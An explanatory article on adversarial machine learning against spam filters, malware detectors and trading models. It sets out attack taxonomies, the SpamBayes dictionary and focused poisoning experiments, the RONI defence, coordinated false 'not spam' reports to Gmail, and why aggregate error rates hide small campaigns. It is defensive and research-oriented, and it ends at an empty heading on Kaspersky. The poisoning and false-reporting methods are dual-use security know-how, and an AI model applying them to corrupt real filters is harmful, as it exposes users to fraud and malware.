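# Manipulating spam filters, antivirus and trading models, and what their performance metrics show

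## How deployed classifiers are trained, attacked and measured

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class, such as spam or legitimate, using rules learned from examples. Engineers collect many items whose class they already know, and a learning algorithm searches for the rules that make the fewest mistakes on them. Mail providers use classifiers to keep out spam and phishing, the messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. Antivirus companies use them to recognise malicious files that no analyst has looked at yet. Trading firms use them, and similar models that output a number instead of a class, to predict from recent orders, prices and news whether a price is about to rise or fall.

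Spam filters, antivirus software and trading models all process material supplied by strangers. Spammers write the spam, malware authors build the files, and anyone with a brokerage account can place an order. Some of these people profit when the classifier gets their item wrong. Operators also keep retraining their classifiers on incoming material, so an opponent's items can end up among the training examples.

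There are too many emails and files to check them all by hand. Microsoft screened 5.2 billion emails on an average day and blocked new malware files about 4.7 million times a day between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2026). Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, and a Google security whitepaper for business customers says Gmail's malware scanner processes more than 300 billion attachments a week. Trading firms keep their models private, so the scale of use there is harder to estimate.

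### From arrival to retraining

A spam filter first converts each email into features, which are measurable properties such as the words it contains, the domain that sent it and the type of any attached file. All later steps use these features rather than the message as a person would read it. The sender controls most of the features, so this is the first point where an outsider can supply data. Evasion means altering an input so that a trained classifier misclassifies it.

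A learned formula then combines the features into a score. SpamBayes, an open-source filter that researchers later mistrained on purpose, scores each word by how often it appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail, then combines the word scores into one. Mail that scores above a threshold goes to the spam folder and the rest goes to the inbox, though SpamBayes has two thresholds, with an "unsure" band between them. Outsiders cannot change the threshold, but they can often see how the filter sorts a message by opening an account and mailing it to themselves.

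Some time after the classifier's verdict, a fraction of the messages get a label recording what they really were, when a user presses the "report spam" button or an analyst reads the message. Outsiders can influence these labels too, because anyone with an account can press the button. The operator then adds recent messages and their labels to the training data and retrains the classifier. This gives outsiders another way to influence it, because a message sent today may be a training example next week, whatever the sender's intent. Poisoning means altering a classifier's training data so that it learns something the attacker wants.

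Malware classifiers go through the same loop, except that attackers don't assign the labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that attackers can submit files to the threat-sharing platforms from which training sets are drawn, while antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. In trading, the features often come from the limit order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell an asset, by price and size. The label is the price's next move. A trader who places orders therefore changes the model's inputs directly and, if those orders also move the price, changes its labels too.

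Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the training step as an optimisation. From a set of candidate rules, the algorithm picks the rule f that minimises

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

where the sum runs over all training examples, x is an item, y its label, and ℓ the penalty for the gap between the label and the rule's answer. The second term, ρ(f), penalises complicated rules, and λ sets how heavily. An attacker who gets examples into the training set adds terms to the sum. Nothing in the formula distinguishes those terms from the honest ones, and the algorithm will bend the rule to fit them if there are enough of them or if they pull hard enough.

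The method also assumes that the items a classifier classifies after training come from the same distribution as the items it trained on, which Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption. Harmful mail constantly violates this assumption. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. Microsoft's review of email threats from April to June 2026 shows a slower change. PDF attachments carried 79% of phishing attacks that used QR codes in April but 58% in June, when the share carried by Word documents rose to 40%. This change over time in what harmful and harmless items look like is called concept drift, and it makes an old model less accurate.

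Operators retrain classifiers to correct for drift, but retraining also gives attackers a chance to introduce poisoned examples. An operator who stopped retraining a spam filter would shut out those examples, but the filter would soon be out of date. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same problem in detectors for industrial control systems. Plant operators retrain these detectors because sensor readings drift in normal operation. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors so that a real attack later resembles data the detector was trained on.

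### Errors and base rates

A classifier produces a false positive when it flags a harmless item as harmful, and a false negative when it passes a harmful item as harmless. Trading models have no harmful class, but they make similar errors when they predict a move that never comes or fail to predict one that does.

Accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, depends partly on the base rate, the share of harmful items among everything that arrives. Suppose a provider receives a million messages a day, half of them spam, and its filter misses 2% of the spam and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate mail. That makes 10,000 false negatives and 500 false positives, for an accuracy of 98.95%. If spam falls to a tenth of the mail and the filter's error rates stay the same, it misses 2,000 spam messages and flags 900 legitimate ones. Accuracy rises to 99.71%, even though the filter is no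 better.

The effect is much worse when harms are rare. If a scanner checks a million files, of which 100 are malicious, it might catch 99 of them and wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless files, or about 1,000. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, would be only 9%, although its recall, the share of malware it catches, would be 99%. Its accuracy would be 99.90%, lower than the 99.99% that a program would score by passing every file.

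Base rates can also change sharply from month to month. In April 2026, Microsoft recorded nearly 9 million attacks by business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or executive. That was 121% more than in March, and the count fell to 3.4 million in May. A few very large campaigns appear to have caused the spike. A filter's overall accuracy would have changed over those months for reasons unrelated to its quality.

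The counts that companies publish have a related weakness, because they include only what the filters detect. *Phishing Threats Totaled 7.3 Billion in Q3 2026* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that Microsoft detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026 and 7.3 billion in the third, with September up 41% on August. The small fall between the quarters could mean that criminals sent less phishing, or that they sent more and the filters missed more of it.

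### Kinds of attack

Barreno and colleagues developed the most widely used way of sorting attacks on classifiers, which makes three distinctions. The first is whether the attacker influences the training data (a *causative* attack) or only sends inputs to a classifier that is already trained (an *exploratory* one). The second is whether the attacker wants harmful items to get through, which violates *integrity*, or good items to be blocked, which violates *availability*. The third is whether the attack is aimed at one particular item (*targeted*) or a broad class of items (*indiscriminate*). The three distinctions are independent, so there are eight combinations, though they treat the third as a sliding scale.

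NIST's 2025 taxonomy keeps much of this scheme but changes the terms. It sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Causative attacks, which happen at the training stage, are called poisoning. Exploratory attacks that get a harmful item through happen at the deployment stage and are called evasion. "Integrity" and "availability" remain as goals, alongside privacy, which Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) had already added to the original scheme in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a conference paper with the same title as the NIST document. The table compares the two vocabularies, using spam examples made up by Barreno and colleagues. The matches are approximate, especially in the last row.

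| Attacker's influence | Harm | Example from Barreno and colleagues | Nearest term in Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Harmful items pass | Send innocent mail that resembles a coming spam campaign, so that the retrained filter lets the campaign in | Targeted or backdoor poisoning |
| Training data | Good items blocked | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail | Availability poisoning |
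| Inputs only | Harmful items pass | Disguise the spam | Evasion |
| Inputs only | Service disrupted | Flood an inbox with unwanted mail | Energy-latency attack, which uses inputs chosen to slow the model down |

A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when an input carries a pattern chosen by the attacker. It is the only kind of attack in the NIST scheme that requires the attacker both to plant the pattern in the training data and to put it into the item that has to get past the classifier.

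The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues also separates attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and its training data, while a black-box attacker can submit items and see the verdicts but knows little or nothing else. Most people who attack a commercial filter start out close to the black-box case, which helps explain why evasion is much more common in practice than poisoning. Huang and colleagues observed in 2011 that spammers' known attacks on working filters were mostly attempts to disguise spam. Vassilev and colleagues still describe poisoning as difficult in the real world because it requires some control over training, though they list several documented cases.

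The last of Barreno's three axes matters most to anyone watching a dashboard. Vassilev and colleagues write that availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance metrics because it degrades the classifier overall. Targeted poisoning changes the verdict on a small number of chosen items. Evasion should also change few verdicts, since a disguise that works for one sender's messages doesn't affect how the classifier judges anything else.

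### Why operators rarely know their error rate

All the calculations so far assume that someone knows which messages were spam. Barreno and colleagues state explicitly that the learner has "some way to get the true labels", such as sorting a training set by hand or running items on a test system and watching what they do. This is a fair assumption for a laboratory data set, but a working mail filter has labels for only some of its items, and they arrive late.

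Between 14:08 and 16:52 on 1 June 2026, a single actor sent fraudulent messages to more than 67,000 people at more than 42,000 organisations, in a campaign that Microsoft later analysed. The messages contained no malicious link or attachment and passed the usual checks on the sender's domain. They asked recipients to reply with customer payment records or to change the account that receives an executive's salary. A correct label that arrived the next morning would have been too late to block any of the messages. The average organisation had fewer than two recipients, so security staff who looked only at their own company's mail had almost no evidence of a pattern.

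Many labels come from users, who label only what they notice. According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from the end of 2024, users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier. This is decent evidence that inboxes got cleaner, but it counts only the scams that people recognised. If a message fools both the filter and the reader, the reader may never report it, or may do so only weeks later when the money is missing. Users report legitimate messages wrongly sent to spam even less often, because they find them only if they go looking.

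Measurements can also miss attacks among items that nobody checks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, which sent pages to human analysts when its verdict was uncertain. Among 4,600 such pages, the researchers found 100 that attackers had doctored to evade detection, mostly by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring images. A page altered well enough for the detector to confidently classify it as harmless would not have been sent to the analysts, so the 100 cannot be used to estimate how many got past the detector.

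Microsoft (2026) publishes quarterly benchmarks that compare its mail filter with competitors' on real traffic rather than synthetic tests. These comparisons can reveal messages that one product missed and another caught, but not messages that all of them missed.

Google's best-known figure is that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If Gmail blocks 10 million messages a minute, or 14.4 billion a day, a miss rate of 0.1% would let through about 14 million more each day. That is very few for each of Gmail's 2.5 billion users, but it is still a large number of messages. To count them, someone must first identify them as misses, because the filter classified them all as legitimate mail.

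Trading firms have the advantage of free labels, because market prices show within seconds or minutes whether each prediction was right. But these labels don't show why a prediction failed. Even good models lose often, and a loss caused by another trader's deception looks like any other loss.

### A small campaign inside a large average

A successful attack might not show up in the error rate, even if the operator could label any message correctly by reading it.

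Suppose a filter receives 500,000 spam messages a day and misses 2% of them, or 10,000. One spammer sends 200 of these messages, and the filter misses them at the same 2% rate, so about 4 get through each day. Then the spammer finds a disguise that works every time, or succeeds in poisoning the training data, and all 200 get through. The filter now misses 10,196 messages a day, and its miss rate rises from 2.00% to 2.04%.

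The operator checks quality by reading a random sample of 5,000 of the day's spam messages. This sample contained an average of 100 misses before the attack and now contains an average of 102. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 10, so counts of 95, 102 and 108 are all unremarkable. The attack has raised the expected count by a fifth of one standard deviation.

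Reading a bigger sample does not solve the problem. For the shift to reach two standard deviations, a common bar for taking a change seriously, the operator would have to read about 510,000 spam messages, more than arrive in a day. Even counting every miss would leave some doubt, because the daily total also fluctuates. If misses were independent, the total's standard deviation would be about 99, and the attack would add roughly twice that many misses. Real misses come in batches, since one spammer's messages tend to succeed or fail together, so the total fluctuates more and the attack is harder to see.

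The numbers are invented, but the real proportions are less favourable. Microsoft detected 2.4 billion phishing emails in June 2026. If its filters had missed the whole campaign of 1 June, with one message sent to each of the 67,000 recipients, the month's miss rate would have risen by less than 0.003 percentage points.

An indiscriminate attack on the same hypothetical provider would be much easier to detect. Suppose an attacker poisons the filter so that it blocks 5% of legitimate mail instead of 0.1%. In a hand-checked sample of 5,000 legitimate messages, false positives would rise from about 5 to about 250. The increase would be obvious without a statistical test, and users would probably have complained first.

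The 200 messages stand out if the operator counts them separately, because the miss rate within the campaign went from 2% to 100%. But the operator first has to know that the 200 belong together, which the overall error rate doesn't show. Microsoft could treat the messages of 1 June as one campaign because they shared a sending domain and carried the formatting traces of a single script.

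## Poisoning the SpamBayes filter through its training mail

By 2008, SpamBayes had been downloaded more than 700,000 times. That year, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) at the University of California, Berkeley, showed two ways to attack the filter through the mail used to retrain it. They tested both attacks in the laboratory, on stored mail. One made the filter block ordinary mail of all kinds. The other made it block a single message that the attacker knew was coming, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.

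The experiments assume that an organisation filters everyone's mail with one copy of SpamBayes and retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly, on whatever has arrived. The attacker can write any message text but has little control over the headers, and the organisation always trains on the attack messages as spam. That label is correct, because the messages are unsolicited mail from a stranger and may even contain a normal advertisement. Researchers now call such attacks clean-label poisoning. Every planted example is correctly labelled, so checking the labels by hand would reveal no errors. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, also doubted that ordinary users could tell whether a given spam message would damage the filter.

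### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes breaks each message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include pieces of web addresses and headers. It records whether a word appears in a message, not how often. For each word w, it compares how common the word is in past spam and in past legitimate mail, or "ham":

P(w) = Nₕ·Nₛ(w) / (Nₕ·Nₛ(w) + Nₛ·Nₕ(w))

Here Nₛ and Nₕ are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and Nₛ(w) and Nₕ(w) are the numbers of those messages that contain the word w. Words typical of spam score near 1, and words typical of ham score near 0.

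These raw scores are unreliable for rare words. A word that has appeared only once, in a spam message, would score a perfect 1. SpamBayes therefore pulls every score towards a neutral value x:

f(w) = [s / (s + N(w))]·x + [N(w) / (s + N(w))]·P(w)

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets the strength of the pull. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives the defaults as x = 0.5 and s = 1. With these values, the word that appeared once gets 0.75 instead of 1, while a word that appeared in a hundred messages keeps almost exactly its raw score.

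To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores by Fisher's method, a standard way of merging the results of independent statistical tests:

H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ log f(w))

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

The sum runs over the n chosen words, and χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. If most of the words are typical of spam, their logarithms are close to zero, so the sum is small and H is near 1. S is the same calculation with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w), so it is near 1 when most of the words are typical of ham. This is the opposite of what the letters suggest. The message score I runs from 0 to 1. By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if I is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure otherwise.

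Suppose the training set holds 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and a word appears in 50 of the ham and 5 of the spam. Its raw score is 5/55, or 0.09. An attacker then sends 101 messages that contain the word, and the organisation trains on them as spam. The word now appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its raw score rises to 0.68. Smoothing changes either score only slightly.

The attack affects rare words more. A word that had appeared in two ham messages and no spam would start with a smoothed score of 0.17, and the same 101 messages would raise it to 0.98. A word that had appeared in 2,500 ham messages and 500 spam messages would also start at 0.17 but rise only to 0.19.

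Small changes in the scores of many words add up. If a message has ten significant words, each like the one whose score went from 0.09 to 0.68, its overall score rises from less than 0.001 to about 0.84. SpamBayes would have delivered this message before the attack but would label it unsure afterward.

### Blocking ordinary mail

Adding a word to an attack message raises that word's score and doesn't change the scores of the other words in the attack. A higher word score generally raises the score of any future message containing the word, or at least doesn't lower it, so the attacker has a reason to include as many words as possible. An attacker who knows only the language of the victim's mail can approximate this by sending a whole dictionary, which Nelson and colleagues call a dictionary attack. The aim is to show the victim more advertisements by making the filter so unreliable that the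 victim switches it off, or at least has to search the spam folder for missing mail.

They tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails, which combines mail from the energy company Enron with added spam. The attack messages contained 90,000 common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. With 101 of these messages in a training set of 10,000, or 1%, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An English dictionary with more words did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings common in email. In Nelson's dissertation, the corresponding figures are 37% for the Usenet words, 18% for the dictionary and 96% for a simulated attack with every possible word.

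Barreno and colleagues later repeated the attacks on smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% attack mail, and also reported the effect on spam. The last column of the table averages the percentages of ham and spam that SpamBayes labelled correctly, which would be its accuracy on mail that is half spam.

| Words in the attack | Ham labelled ham | Ham labelled unsure | Ham labelled spam | Spam labelled spam | Accuracy |
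|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% | 88.5% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% | 82% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% | 73% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% | 52% |

An operator who tracked only the share of spam caught would conclude that the filter had improved. Accuracy falls, but by only 6.5 percentage points with the English dictionary, even though about a third of legitimate mail no longer gets the right label. The clearest sign of the damage is the false positive rate, which rises from almost zero to 12% even with the English dictionary.

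The attack also leaves a trace in the training data before anyone retrains the filter, because the attack messages, though few, are very long. When they made up 2% of the messages in the 2008 experiment, they contained between six and seven times as many tokens as all the other training mail combined. Counting tokens would make the attack obvious, even though it could easily be overlooked in a count of messages.

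### Blocking one expected message

An attacker who knows roughly what a message will say only needs to send spam containing the words it is likely to use. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack and give the example of a contractor who sends the victim spam that mentions competing companies, their products and their employees. Once the filter has trained on this spam, it is more likely to block the competitors' bids.

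In a test of this attack, a simulated attacker targeted 20 legitimate messages and guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability. The training set had 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and the attacker added 300 more. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter changed its verdict on 12 of the 20 targets. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but the result shows that an attacker doesn't need to know the exact text. The spam scores of the words in the attack rose sharply, while those of the target's other words fell only slightly.

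In the first experiment, an attacker who sent only 100 messages and guessed about half the words caused the filter to misclassify 32% of the targets. Nelson's dissertation reports a much stronger result from a revised experiment, in which 101 attack messages in a 10,000-message inbox changed the filter's verdict more than 90% of the time. The revised experiment used only targets with more than 100 tokens, and the attacker always knew exactly half the words. In the first experiment, that share had varied by chance from message to message.

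None of these experiments measured the filter's overall accuracy after a focused attack, but one blocked message should barely change it. Some other messages may use the same words and get higher spam scores too, though most of their words will have normal scores.

A later experiment with a different classifier supports this expectation. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes a targeted poisoning attack on an Android malware detector. The attacker planted harmless apps that shared some features with one malicious app, so that the retrained detector would let it through. About half of the attacks succeeded, with an average of 77 planted apps, and the detector kept 99% of its performance on other apps.

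A focused attack is easy to see in the scores of individual words for anyone who knows which message it targets. Nelson and colleagues knew the target, and when they plotted the score of every word in it before and after the attack, many of the scores had clearly shifted towards spam. A real victim would need to check those words before the message arrived or find it in the spam folder afterwards, and someone who is not expecting a bid from a particular company has no reason to look for one.

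Nelson also tested an attack that gets spam into the inbox. It works only if users train the filter on some of the attacker's mail as legitimate. The attacker sends harmless-looking messages with the same kind of headers as the spam that will follow, so the filter learns to associate those headers with legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled less than 10% of the training mail could get nearly 90% of the later spam labelled ham or unsure. The attack had very little effect on other mail, whether legitimate or spam.

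### Use outside the laboratory

Shortly after the paper appeared, Justin Mason, a developer of the SpamAssassin filter, pointed out on the SpamBayes mailing list that a technical report had described a very similar attack in 2004 (Mason, 2008, *interesting paper*). He had not seen spammers use it in the four years since.

Nelson's dissertation reproduces four messages, dated from 2006 to 2010, that advertised nothing and consisted of long strings of unrelated words. Three contained many rare words, and training a filter on them would probably have made it count those words as signs of spam. Nelson considered this strong evidence that some mail sent to colleagues might have been an attack on their filter, but did not see such messages in the numbers needed to poison a large commercial service.

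An attacker needs about 100 messages to supply 1% of a 10,000-message training set. If a filter trained on the spam that Gmail blocks in a day, 1% would be more than 100 million messages. A dictionary attack is therefore far more plausible against a personal filter or a small organisation's own filter. Large providers, like SpamAssassin, also combine many signals besides the words in a message, so the same damage to the word scores would change fewer verdicts.

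### Rejecting messages that do harm

Mason suggested limiting the number of tokens that the filter learns from each message. This would stop the simplest dictionary attack and have little effect on legitimate messages in the Enron collection, fewer than 1% of which exceed 5,000 tokens. Nelson objects that the collection lacks many of the original attachments, so real messages may be longer. An attacker could also divide the words among more messages.

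Nelson and colleagues proposed to test what each message does to the filter, whatever its length. Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains two small filters that differ by a single message:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the training pool as a small training set, and another 50 as a test set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the message under examination.
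3. Compare how many of the 50 test messages each filter gets right.
4. Repeat this with five random draws and average the results.
5. Leave the message out of the real training set if it caused too many extra errors.

The small training set makes the test sensitive, since one more message changes a filter trained on 20 messages much more than one trained on 10,000. In the first trial, every dictionary attack message reduced the number of correctly labelled ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in the test set. None of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between those two numbers would have caught every attack message without rejecting any ordinary spam.

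RONI separated attack messages from harmless ones less cleanly in the larger trial by Barreno and colleagues, who used sets of 100 messages and rejected any message that did unusually large damage compared with a sample of normal mail. It again removed every dictionary attack message, but it also removed about 3% of harmless ones. When they trained the filter on the remaining harmless mail, the share of ham it labelled correctly fell from 97% to 95%. The share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate.

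Computing time was a bigger drawback. Testing every message made training take about a hundred times as long, though the code was not optimised. RONI could also slow the filter's response to new kinds of spam. The first examples of a new campaign may look more like legitimate mail than like older spam, so training on them may cause errors on the test set. RONI would then discard the messages the filter most needs to learn from.

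RONI does not stop the focused attack, because its test set consists of mail that has already arrived, while the attack affects a message that hasn't been sent yet. The attack message appears harmless unless some of the old messages happen to use the same words. In the larger trial, when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, RONI removed only 7% of attack messages, not much more than the 3.1% of harmless spam it removed by mistake. When the attacker knew every word, RONI removed 25%, because the attack messages then had more words in common with other mail, but only 21% of the targets got the correct label.

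### Moving the thresholds

A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham. If all scores go up together, spam still scores higher than ham, and the filter may only need new thresholds. Nelson and colleagues therefore trained a filter on half of the available mail, scored the other half with it, and used those scores to set the thresholds. For any possible cut-off t, they calculated

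g(t) = Nₛ(below t) / (Nₛ(below t) + Nₕ(above t))

where Nₛ(below t) is the number of spam messages with scores below t, and Nₕ(above t) is the number of ham messages with scores above it. If the filter used t as its only threshold, g(t) would be the share of its errors that were missed spam. They set the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where it is 0.95, or at 0.10 and 0.90 in a second version.

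With these dynamic thresholds, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam, even under heavy attack, and it labelled only a moderate amount as unsure. But it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set. Users would have to sort through that spam themselves, so the filter would save them little work. An operator who tracked only false positives would think the defence had worked, and would need to check the number of unsure messages to notice the problem.

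The method also has no obvious way to stop a focused attack. Such an attack raises the score of one legitimate message above those of other legitimate messages, and changing the threshold cannot restore that message's original rank.

### Later tests of these defences

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) found that research on spam filters has mostly been about evasion, especially adding innocent words to spam. Much of the later evidence about RONI comes from other kinds of models.

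*Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) tested RONI on models that predict a number instead of a class. The defence did not work consistently, and in some cases the model made larger errors with it than without it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that RONI needs some trusted training data, and that attackers might contaminate even this data with examples that look correct to a human checker. The SpamBayes experiments drew their test messages from the same pool as the rest of the training mail, so an attack already in the pool could have affected the test.

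The Android experiment in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* directly tested RONI against targeted poisoning. RONI often failed to finish in the time allowed. In the 97 successful attacks where it did finish, it found none of the planted apps. RONI examines training items one at a time, and each of these apps did little harm on its own. The method was impractical for neural networks because it would have required training more than 50,000 of them for each level of harm to be tested. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) also criticises RONI for using samples inefficiently.

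A modified version called target-aware RONI checks whether each training item makes the classifier misjudge one particular target. It reversed 15% of the attacks on the Android detector. It reversed 40% of those on a classifier that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, but that classifier kept only 67% of its performance. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) notes that the defender also has to know what the attacker is targeting. A company expecting an important bid could perhaps write an imitation of it and test the filter on that, but it couldn't do this for every message it might receive.

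Newer defences have not solved the problem. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested several against targeted poisoning of malware detectors, including some that removed the most suspicious 5% of training files in each class. In one of its two settings, with no defence, an average of 92% of the attacker's chosen files got the verdict the attacker wanted. A few defences reduced this share for particular detectors, but for most combinations of defence and detector it stayed close to the undefended level.

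## False user reports to Gmail and a test on Kaspersky's mail filter

The attackers in the SpamBayes experiments could choose the words of their messages but not the labels. Webmail also gives outsiders some control over the labels, through the "spam" and "not spam" buttons. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research at the time, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that spammers made at least four large attempts to mistrain Gmail's classifier this way between late November 2017 and early 2018.

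### How a report becomes a label

Users who mark an inbox message as "spam" report a false negative to the provider, and users who mark a message in the spam folder as "not spam" report a false positive. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, calls this feedback "key" to Gmail's filtering and writes that the filters learn from it. The filters also use other signals, such as the sender's domain and IP address.

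Suppose a filter much simpler than Gmail's scores each sending domain by the share of user reports that mark its mail as spam. A domain with 900 "spam" reports and 100 "not spam" reports scores 0.90. If spammers then file 2,000 false "not spam" reports, the score drops to 900/3,000, or 0.30.

Users rarely look in their spam folders, so there are few honest reports to offset false "not spam" reports. For the same reason, Gmail's engineers consider it worse to lose a good message than to let spam through, according to *In-depth analysis of the lessons we learned while protecting gmail users* (Bursztein, 2016). A "not spam" report is evidence of the error they most want to avoid, so they can't simply ignore such reports.

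Honest reports are also unreliable. *Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse*, an earlier post in Bursztein's 2018 series, says that many Gmail users report mailing lists they chose to join. In 2015, Gmail made it easier to unsubscribe and to block senders, partly to reduce this confusion. A report that contradicts the filter may come from a spammer, a user who lost interest in a newsletter, or someone who found a real mistake.

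### What is known about the attempts

In a 2018 post, Bursztein wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups "regularly" reported huge numbers of spam messages to Gmail as legitimate. He called this model skewing, a form of poisoning that tries to move the boundary between what a classifier accepts and what it rejects. Unlike the SpamBayes experiments, these were real attacks on a working service.

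The post is good evidence that spammers attack the labels, but it doesn't report whether any of the attempts succeeded, how far the classifier moved, or how much extra spam reached inboxes. It also doesn't name the measurement that revealed the attempts. The figure of "at least four" includes only the large attempts that Google noticed, and Google may have missed smaller or better disguised ones.

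In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) found large-scale false voting in four months of data from a big webmail provider they do not name. Spammers used automated programs to vote "not spam" on incoming spam from hijacked accounts. The false votes let the computers sending the spam continue for longer before the filter blocked them. Existing detection methods could not find these accounts. A new method, which looked for clusters of related accounts, identified 1.1 million that may have been hijacked, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

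Gmail's filtering has changed since both accounts were written. By the end of 2024, Google had added a large language model trained on phishing, malware and spam, which reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before. Such a model could help recognise false complaints about legitimate mail. But Google's figure covers only messages that users reported as spam, so it does not show whether the model also checks "not spam" reports.

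Since 8 September 2026, verified US political committees have been able to avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering if they keep their spam rate below 0.3%, according to *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political, fundraising emails* (Horne, 2026). *The BIG Gmail Inbox Shift that Nonprofits Newsletter Writers need to Know* (Gudeman, 2026) describes this as the rate of user complaints over 14 days. If so, a committee that sends 100,000 messages in two weeks would reach the limit with 300 complaints, and its opponents could join the mailing list and file them.

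That attack is hypothetical, but people have abused other feedback systems in similar ways. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down the app store rankings. Bursztein advises operators to check whether feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence before penalising anyone.

### Limits on each contributor

One of the three safeguards Bursztein recommends against model skewing is to sample the training data so that no small group of users or IP addresses supplies a large part of it. The operator can cap the number of examples per user, or give each further report from the same user less weight.

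Suppose the 2,000 false reports in the earlier example came from 20 accounts that filed 100 each. With a cap of five reports per account, only 100 false reports would count, and the domain's score would fall from 0.90 to 0.82 instead of to 0.30. Giving each additional report from the same account less weight can have about the same effect. If an account's second report counts for half, its third for a third and so on, 100 reports count as about five.

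Neither method would affect 2,000 accounts that filed one false report each. The spammers whom Ramachandran and colleagues studied had more than enough accounts to do this. Bursztein notes that limits on individual accounts and addresses have helped create a black market in both. A cap still makes an attack more expensive, but the operator also needs a way to recognise accounts that act together.

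### Comparing the new model with the old

An operator can also measure how much a newly trained classifier differs from the one already in use. In a dark launch, this works as follows:

1. Train the new classifier, but let the old one continue to decide where mail goes.
2. Run the new classifier on the same incoming messages and record its verdicts without acting on them.
3. Count the messages on which the two classifiers disagree.
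4. If there are unusually many, find out why before releasing the new classifier.

Bursztein also suggests A/B testing, which lets the new classifier handle a fraction of real traffic, and backtesting, which runs it on stored data. When both classifiers receive the same messages, a change in the base rate of spam cannot explain a difference between their results.

Comparing the old and new classifiers' verdicts is a difficult way to detect poisoning, because retraining should change some verdicts to keep up with new spam. Suppose a normal update changes 0.5% of verdicts, or 5,000 in a million messages. If a poisoned update also lets through a campaign of 200 messages, the count rises to 5,200, which may be within the usual variation. If the spammers send the campaign only after the release, the comparison will include none of its messages. The old classifier is also a poor reference if earlier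 false reports have skewed it.

### Testing against a golden set

A golden set is a curated, protected collection of test items that a new model must classify correctly before release. Bursztein recommends including both known attacks and normal content. False user reports cannot change the labels as long as the operator controls them.

Suppose a golden set holds 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the current filter misses 2% of the spam, or 100 messages. If false reports cause the filter to miss 10% of every kind of spam, it will miss about 500 messages in the golden set. The operator will see the increase and stop the release.

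Suppose the false reports concern mail from a single domain that spammers registered last week, and the golden set contains no mail from that domain. The new filter can let through every message from it and still get the same score as before, because any two classifiers that agree on every item in a golden set score the same, however much they disagree on other mail.

Adding a random sample of fresh mail to the set helps only a little, because a small campaign would make up too little of the sample to stop a release. The operator could add many examples of the campaign after discovering it, but that mainly protects against a repeat.

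The earlier post in Bursztein's series also recommends monitoring a classifier after release for a fall in detected attacks or a spike in user reports. Both signals are hard to interpret. According to Bursztein's 2016 post, Gmail's engineers often saw 40 times as many attacks as on the previous day, so detections can fall sharply because a wave of attacks has ended. User reports are unreliable because spammers falsify them.

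### Kaspersky's attack on its own model

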